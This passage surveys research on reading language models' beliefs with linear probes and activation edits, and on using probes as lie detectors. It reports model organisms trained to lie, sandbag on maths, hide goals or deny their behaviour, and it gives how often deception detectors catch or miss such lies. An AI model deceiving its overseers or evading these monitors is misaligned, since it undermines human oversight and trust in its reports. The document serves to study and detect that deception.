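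Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues define degrees of belief without a probe in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). They ask the model whether a statement is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways it could say yes, and divide by the total for yes and no together. If the model gives 30% to "yes" and its equivalents, 10% to "no" and its equivalents, and 60% to evasive replies, its degree of belief is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't work for models that can lie, which are the models people most want to probe.

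### Information, use and misrepresentation

The uncle's reversed tips contain information about stock prices, but they play no part in his decisions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, separates these two matters. She proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a noun is singular:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
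2. **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition. *Language Models as Models of Language*, a 2024 survey, describes how to test the others. If removing the information makes the model worse at its task, that is evidence that the model uses it. If correcting the activations where the probe's reading is wrong improves the model's performance, that is evidence of misrepresentation.

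Harding includes the third condition because a representation should help to explain failures as well as successes. In one of her imagined cases, the model BERT rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the condition out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. But the possibility of error matters a great deal for belief, because a model can believe something false, and a probe that always reported the truth would then be wrong about what the model believes.

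### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein adapt these ideas to belief and propose four requirements. For each requirement, the table gives one rival property that it excludes and one that it does not exclude.

| Requirement | What it demands | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers on settled facts that the model should know | Contains the word "not" | Accepted by the scientific community |
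| Coherence | Consistent answers across negations, rewordings and combined statements | True and contains no negation | Believed by a consistent but mistaken person |
| Uniformity | One signal, read in the same way, for every subject | A feature that matches truth only for cities | Found in reference works |
| Use | The model relies on the signal as it would on a belief | An idle signal, like the reversed tips | Any rival that also guides the output |

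Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probes relied on accuracy alone, and CCS relies on a limited form of coherence. Neither kind of probe is trained for uniformity alone or for use alone, although training on many datasets at once is a way to seek uniformity.

To be coherent, the method should give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. It should also give the same score to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because they describe the same situation. If it works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author", it should also work on the two joined by "and".

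The reason for requiring uniformity is more practical. If a model tracked truth in a different way for every subject, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them on a subject where the answers were unknown. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in the separate directions that Marks and Tegmark found for plain and negated statements. They expect better methods to make the requirement easier to meet, for example by predicting which layer encodes the model's judgement of a complicated sentence.

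### Accuracy and false beliefs

Requiring accuracy seems odd when one reason to look for a model's beliefs is to find the false ones. Supervised probes trained on correct labels have the same problem, because training penalises them for reporting any false belief the model holds about a training statement.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer with the principle of charity, an idea from the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language has to assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but doesn't have to assume this about monetary policy. Similarly, the accuracy requirement applies only to questions on which the model very probably has true beliefs. Once a method works on those questions, researchers can use it to look for false beliefs elsewhere.

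This removes the contradiction but doesn't solve the identification problem, because common opinion is also right about obvious things. An interpreter can keep revising a translation as the speaker talks and acts, but a finished probe applies the same direction to new cases.

Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, which would allow for a model whose training text had misled it. They rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet, and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones. They allowed a possible exception for models trained on curated or synthetic text, which might form beliefs that aren't accurate at all.

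### Do the four together identify belief?

A signal could meet all four requirements and still represent what a well-informed reader would accept, which differs from the truth wherever experts are wrong. Such a signal would be accurate on settled facts, coherent if the reader reasons consistently, and available for every subject. Using it would also help a model imitate careful human writing.

If a model relied on such a signal for everything and contained no better-informed signal, it is hard to see what else its belief could be. But some models contain two candidates. Mallen and colleagues could still decode the right answers from their models when the models gave Bob's wrong ones. A test of accuracy would pick the right answers as the belief, but a simple test of use would pick Bob's, because they match the output.

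However, a model can use a signal without matching it in its output. To tell a rival the opposite of a secret bit, for example, a model has to use the true bit. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would behave quite differently. Testing whether a model uses a signal therefore requires some idea of what the model is trying to do, which researchers often lack. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four requirements as matters of degree, so a signal that meets them better is more belief-like, and they don't prove that only one signal can qualify.

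### Do language models have beliefs at all?

Some critics doubt that there is anything for a belief probe to find. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that combines sequences of words without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. In his view, it contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, and people are speaking figuratively when they say that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda.

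Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit can still have beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help her make money. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text. They concede that accurate beliefs don't help with every task, and that in some environments it isn't worth forming beliefs at all. Whether a particular model has beliefs is therefore largely an empirical question.

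Hofweber and colleagues raise a doubt that this reply doesn't answer. They grant that a model may represent the world, and that an accurate representation may help it predict text. But a belief is defective if it is false, and other representations are not. For example, it is fine to imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but a mistake to believe it. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective when they lead to poor predictions, so a false but simpler picture of the world isn't defective if it predicts the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models don't generally have beliefs, while models further trained to be truthful may.

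On this account, even a perfect truth direction in a model trained only on text would not be a belief. It is unclear whether further training would make it one. Hofweber and colleagues note that when people reward a model for truthful answers, they are rewarding the answers they believe are true. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator can do well in training for the same reason.

Another approach sets the nature of belief aside and asks whether attributing beliefs helps to predict what a model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs. Some were probabilities and others were decisions, including bets. They then tried to explain all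 16 with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed that

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$. A higher $z$ thus always makes "yes" more likely, but each decision can have its own threshold.

For the most capable models, a value of $z$ inferred from some outputs predicted the others well. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. The probabilities that one of the best models gave when asked captured over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way.

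Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their test also doesn't show whose view $z$ expresses, because a model that consistently answered and decided as its trainers would could do equally well. Nor is the probability a model states always a fixed property of the model. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which chain of reasoning preceded them.

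If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, a model could have them without any truth direction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes this view and says that an explicit representation might be enough for belief but isn't necessary. On this view, a probe's failure wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs.

### Editing a statement from false to true

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a signal is to change its activations and see how its output changes. To find which activations to change, Marks and Tegmark first ran LLaMA-2-13B on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", replacing one activation at a time with the corresponding one from "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Three groups of activations affected whether the model labelled the statement true. One was at the name of the city, another held the answer the model was about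 to output, and the third was at the end of the statement, where a judgement of the whole sentence could be stored.

They then edited this last group. The prompt contained two Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to judge. They added a probe's direction to the activations of a false statement or subtracted it from those of a true one. They scaled each edit so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one.

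Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. The effect of an edit on false statements is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

If $D$ is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the edit raises the value for false statements to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. The table gives the effects in both directions.

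| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
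| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Edits along directions learned from sentences about cities changed the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish translations, which is good evidence that the model uses something common to both topics. But a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much its edits changed the answers. All three probes trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations well, yet edits with two of them had very little effect on the smaller model.

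The scaling favors the difference-of-means probe. If $u$ is a probe's direction with length 1, and $\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ are the average activations of its true and false training statements, the edit has length $u \cdot (\mu_T - \mu_F)$. This length is greatest when $u$ points along the difference of means, so the other probes made smaller edits. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because logistic regression also had a weaker effect in a later experiment that used edits of equal length.

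The last row most weakens the case that these edits prove belief. Its direction came from nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings, without truth labels, yet it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements. Marks and Tegmark point to the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability on the Spanish translations. On negated translations the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the edits there would better distinguish truth from probability.

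### Moving a premise

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether changing one apparent belief affects another. They used school science questions with premises that support the answer. For example, "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" supports the answer that the city's shortest day is in December. They shifted LLaMA-2-13B's representations of the premises towards "false" along a truth direction, then measured where its representations of the answers lay along that direction.

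The scores of supported answers fell and those of contradicted answers rose, as they should if the model reasons from premises to conclusions. The effects were modest, at most about ten percentage points, and were measured in the probe's score for the answer, not in the model's output. A signal for what the text treats as correct could spread from premise to answer in the same way. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

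Their other tests found clear failures of coherence. On LLaMA-2-7B, replacing a premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence should not have changed the answer's score, but for probes trained without premises, it often had about as much effect as the real premise. Training with premises reduced this to between 40% and 70% on the science questions, which is still a large effect for irrelevant text.

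Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of the model OLMo. In the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions, probe scores depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. A probe may therefore partly measure what the prompt asserts, even when that conflicts with the model's own assessment.

### Why a rival can pass the test

Suppose truth adds a vector $t$ to the activations and plausibility adds a perpendicular vector $r$. If the two properties agree on the training data, a difference-of-means probe points along $t + r$. If the rest of the model uses only $r$ to choose its answer, adding $t + r$ to the activations for a false statement still changes the answer, but only because of $r$. The experiment would seem to show that the model uses truth.

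Harding anticipates this difficulty. A proper test has to remove the information about one property without changing anything else in the activations, but the same numbers can encode many properties at once. The edit must also block every plausible way the later layers might read the property, and nobody has a full list of those.

A large edit can also disrupt the model in general. Researchers check for this by adding random directions of the same size. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a direction for correct answers from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. On Qwen2-7B, accuracy differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes forward and backward along this direction. The difference was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a perpendicular one. Tests on five more models also found effects specific to the learned direction.

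Such controls don't always give clear results. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) pushed models towards the opposite answer while they reasoned. The probe's direction worked better than perpendicular ones on every model, but the perpendicular ones also changed a noticeable share of answers. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an edit's effect on the probability of correct words with its effect on the probability of random words. All of these controls help to rule out general disruption, but none rules out that the direction represents plausibility or common belief, which would also favour correct answers over random ones.

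An edit can have side effects even when it works as intended. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) found a direction that changed a model's answers about what a character in a story believes. Adding that direction while the model answered simple questions about where something was, with no beliefs involved, lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.63.

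### Decodable signals that do little

Other recent experiments suggest that a model may make only weak use of much of what a probe reads, or use it in ways that a single edit doesn't reveal. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) broke the computations of Gemma-2-2B into small features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token, then removed one set at a time.

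| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, more than half of the probe's score could disappear without changing any next token. The separation was weaker for truth, where most of the score depended on features that also contributed to the next token. Part of the contrast follows from the design, since the second row includes only features that the tracing did not link to the next token. Looking at one token is also a narrow test, because a belief might affect only what the model writes later.

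The requirements can conflict, because the signal that is most uniform across kinds of truthfulness may not be the one the model uses most. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared a general truth direction in Llama-8B with directions specific to one kind of truthfulness, using 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions steered the model's behaviour much more effectively overall, although one linked to sycophancy did even more harm than the general direction. The paper concludes that a general direction may be enough for monitoring, while reliable steering seems to need specific ones.

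A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering towards a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. The paper warns against concluding that the activations are irrelevant to the choice. The edits covered only some layers and directions, and the method could not be checked against a direction already known to work on that model. The steering results in the game with allies and rivals were ambiguous in the same way.

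### A broader test of use

Most of these experiments check whether an edit changes a verdict or a single answer. A belief should affect more than that, because people use the same belief for many purposes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy walk. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should recommend the newspaper. If they do the same to "75 is bigger than 50", it should recommend a $75 record player over a $50 one to a buyer who wants to save money.

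Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts could make this test more systematic. An edit to one belief should shift the stated probability, the decisions and the bets together, by the amounts expected from a single change in $z$. A direction that affected only the words "TRUE" and "FALSE" would fail, but the signal for what a well-informed reader would accept could still pass if the model based all its decisions on it.

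## Tests on models whose beliefs are partly known

Editing activations can show that a model uses a signal, but not whether the signal represents what the model believes, what is true, or what the model is about to write. To tell these apart, researchers need statements for which the three differ. The table uses one statement, "The bridge is open".

| Case | Is it true? | Does the model believe it? | Does the model assert or deny it? | A probe that reads the belief correctly can't be tracking |
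|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | Yes | Yes | Asserts | (rules out neither) |
| Lie about a known fact | Yes | Yes | Denies | The model's words |
| Honest mistake | No | Yes | Asserts | The truth |
| Lie by a mistaken model | No | Yes | Denies | Either one |

Mallen and colleagues' quirky models and the game with allies and rivals provide cases like the one in the second row. A probe for truth would pass on these cases. In the last row, the model tries to say something false but accidentally tells the truth. *Telling FIBS* counts this as a knowing falsehood because its definition depends on what the model believes.

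For well-known facts, researchers can usually assume that a capable model believes the truth. For the last two rows, they have to show, without using the probe, that the model believes something false.

### Why a belief is hard to certify

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda attribute a belief to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Beliefs, wants and actions are linked, so someone who knows two of them can often guess the third. We know roughly what animals want, so we can infer some of their beliefs from what they do. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain. A chat model also only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, we can't look at its other actions to tell which statement it believes.

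There may be no precise fact about what a model believes. Suppose you forget your keycard and say you left it at home. Your belief could be described as the belief that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Many such descriptions predict the same behaviour, and perhaps none is the right one. This vagueness matters little if a probe only has to distinguish "at home" from "at the office", but competing descriptions of a language model's beliefs can differ much more.

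An apparent lie may involve no relevant belief. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex. In that case, a probe that detected no lie would be right.

Another possibility is that the model treats the situation as fiction. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often suggested AI safety researchers. They are also unsure whether models treat the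 scenario as real in a popular test where the model plays a trading bot that conceals an insider tip from its boss.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. After a system prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini rarely said otherwise under ordinary questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a researcher who labels it a lie will mark a good probe as wrong.

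### Prompted lies and trained lies

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who in 2025 trained linear probes on activations from pairs of honest and deceptive prompts. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code set the cutoff from the scores of individual tokens, whereas the published method averages the scores over each response. With the corrected cutoff, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test.

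Cooney and colleagues compared this probe with three other detectors:

- **A "did you lie?" probe** reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question.
- **An unrelated-questions classifier** uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.
- **A reasoning judge** is another language model that reads the reasoning written before the answer.

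The first test used prompted lies from 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Each model was given only trivia questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and was instructed either to lie or to be honest. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. A model's answer under the neutral prompt is the evidence of what it believes, and this evidence doesn't depend on any probe. But those answers are also true, so a probe that tracks truth instead of the model's beliefs could do equally well.

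For trained lies, they used model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour or belief. They surveyed seven existing families and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so they trained 13 new organisms from two Qwen models. Some fabricate citations about AI safety, some deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, and some treat every user as a woman or every user as a man. All of them deny their behaviour when asked.

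The gender organisms nearly fit the case in the last row of the table. Nothing in the conversation reveals the user's gender, so "I don't have any information about your gender" is accurate by ordinary standards, but it contradicts the belief the training was meant to instil.

To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had trained the organisms on transcripts that included such reasoning, so the models might have been repeating it without holding the belief. The researchers also gave the gender and maths organisms new tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms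 reasoned about underperforming.

The table gives median results for prompted and trained lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
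| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's accuracy on trained lies is close to chance, but its AUROC is 0.75, so much of its failure comes from the cutoff, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary chat responses. They also prompted an untrained Qwen model with the gender instructions. The first probe was at chance there too, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training weakened that probe's signal.

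The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected for beliefs visible in the reasoning. They acknowledge that such tests are also circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a way of detecting the lie. The tests can therefore include only lies that some method can catch, though in this case that method wasn't one of the probes.

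### Does a probe's failure show that the belief is missing?

Newer probes do better on some of the same organisms. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, nearly all of them conversations in which earlier text shows whether the assistant's statement is false. Their largest probe is a small transformer that combines activations from many tokens and six layers. They tested it on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths.

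The median was 0.908, but a much simpler measure did slightly better, with a median of 0.913. This measure compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie when asked whether it answered truthfully. For these organisms, then, the activations added little information beyond the model's output probabilities.

In one comparison, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and clues in the text can't explain this result. The probe may have detected whether the model had been trained to make that particular denial, rather than whether it was lying. This is less likely because the probe was trained on other kinds of falsehood, but it remains possible.

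The researchers interpret the low score on the maths organism as a success. They argue that the model may not believe, when asked, that it underperforms, so its denial may be honest. But if researchers treat every detection as evidence that a probe works and every miss as evidence that the belief was absent, no result can count against the probe.

Breaking this circle requires evidence from outside the probe, and that evidence is mixed. Cooney and colleagues' maths organisms reasoned about underperforming while solving almost all new maths questions, but not while answering questions about themselves. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite tools that describe activations in words, but these read the same activations as the probe. They also showed the model an example of its hidden behaviour, which raised the probe's AUROC to 0.93. This shows that the probe can detect the lie when the evidence is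 in the conversation, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the belief before.

Their own model organism is a better test. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The model's behaviour is independent evidence that the two cases differ, but it doesn't establish what the model believes about itself in either.

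The same probes detected false answers about politically sensitive topics from models developed in China, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Another language model had labelled the answers true or false. These labels show whether an answer is false, but not whether the model that gave it disbelieved it, so a probe that detects only whether an answer matches generally accepted facts could do just as well.

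Even a perfect belief readout would miss deception by statements that are true but misleading. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that truth probes trained on plain statements flagged 79% to 84% of lies but only 47% to 57% of misleading but true statements.

### False beliefs from training documents

Researchers can create honest mistakes by fine-tuning a model on thousands of generated documents that treat a false claim as fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that this works best when the documents agree with one another and clearly repeat the claim, while the apparent credibility of their sources matters much less. This result is hard to interpret because repetition also makes the model more likely to produce the claim as text. Smith and colleagues point out that knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to establish what it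 believes, so researchers still have to test for the belief.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of documents about people who use AI assistants. One set described users as mostly helping others, another as mostly exploiting them, and the other two gave users more neutral motives. They fitted a truth direction to the original model, using plain and negated statements about cities and Spanish translations, and applied it unchanged to the copies. In each copy, the claims from its own documents scored closer to "true" along this direction than the competing claims did. Negating the claims reversed the effect.

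The evidence from outside the probe is unusually broad. The copies endorsed the account of users in the documents they were trained on, and their estimates of users' motives continued to differ even after they were told that their training had contained false information. In a trust game, a model could send up to $10 to another player, who received three times the amount sent and could return some of it. After seeing a record of the other player exploiting people, the copies trained on documents about exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 when that player was a person and $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

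But the training may have changed the models' preferences as well as their beliefs. When an AI user had a generous record, the copies trained on helpful users and those trained on exploitative users both predicted they would get about $15 back from sending $10, but the copies trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and the others sent $3.70. The games show that training had effects well beyond repeating the documents. They don't show that the truth direction measures beliefs, because a direction for plausibility could have shifted in the same way.

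Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They measured how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the rate was 9% for the original Qwen3-8B and 86% after training on documents about 10,000 other facts. They then rewarded the same behaviour directly with reinforcement learning. This raised the rate on several tests but made it weaker evidence of belief, because a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact.

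They therefore added a check that played no part in the reward. It translates activations from the middle layers into words and counts those like "false" and "wrong". When the tag contained a false fact, the original model's activations produced many such words, while the trained models' activations produced about as few as for true facts. This is useful independent evidence, but a model that had merely stopped assessing the tagged facts might give the same result. The trained models also abandoned the facts when challenged more often than models trained on one fact each.

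### Playing a character

Models also make false statements that they may or may not believe when they role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues had models take on 15 historical characters through a prompt, a list of biographical facts, fine-tuning on answers in character, and a longer procedure called Open Character Training. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data (here, bad medical advice) behaves badly in a much wider range of situations.

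They also tested belief without the probe. They inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In a separate test, they checked whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering a related question. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. As before, probe scores are scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

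| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the first two concern outdated beliefs, while the probe score in the third concerns claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Still, the behavioural tests and the probe both indicate that fine-tuning on in-character answers produced little commitment. Their results match less well for the other two methods, where the models defended false claims about equally often but the probe scores rose by very different amounts.

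Prompts and biographical facts had little effect on the absolute scores, but every method affected some false claims more than others. Relative to their scores when the same model was out of character, false claims that the character would accept scored higher than those the character would reject. On the probe's raw scale, this gap was 0.86 for prompts, 0.46 for biographical facts, 0.93 for fine-tuning on answers and 0.56 for Open Character Training.

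Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may read something other than belief, such as plausibility, and their results give this some support. Outdated claims averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning on answers in character, which implies that they averaged about 0.38 before it. That was already well above the average for false statements, perhaps because outdated claims are subtler errors than those the probe was trained on.

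Probe scores were directly but weakly linked to behaviour. Models defended 27% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation above the average for that character, and 7% of those one standard deviation below. Plausibility could explain some of this difference, because plausible claims should be easier to defend anyway. But the link remained when Sturgeon and colleagues used the change in a claim's score during training instead of the score, which is better evidence that the probe measured something about the model's commitment.

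### Four measures of one answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared a probe with three other measures of a model's confidence, using the same conversations for all four. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, and Tran trained a linear probe on its first answers to predict which were correct. The user then sent another message, and Tran applied the probe to the second answer without retraining it. The other measures were the confidence the model stated, the likelihood it gave to the words of its answer, and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was true. The table shows the average change in each measure.

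| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood of the words | Probe | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the model was wrong and kept its answer after the user asked again, the probe's output rose by 0.38, or by 0.32 on questions the probe was not trained on. The output of a probe that tracked truth should not have risen, but that of a probe that tracked belief might have, if repeating an answer made the model more confident in it.

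The model's behaviour doesn't support that explanation. The probability of "true" hardly changed for these answers. When the user next allowed it to abstain, the model did so on 94% of the questions where it had kept a wrong answer and 62% of those where it had kept a right one. Tran concludes that the probe follows whichever answer the model keeps. Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern, but the result didn't hold for new questions on four other models.
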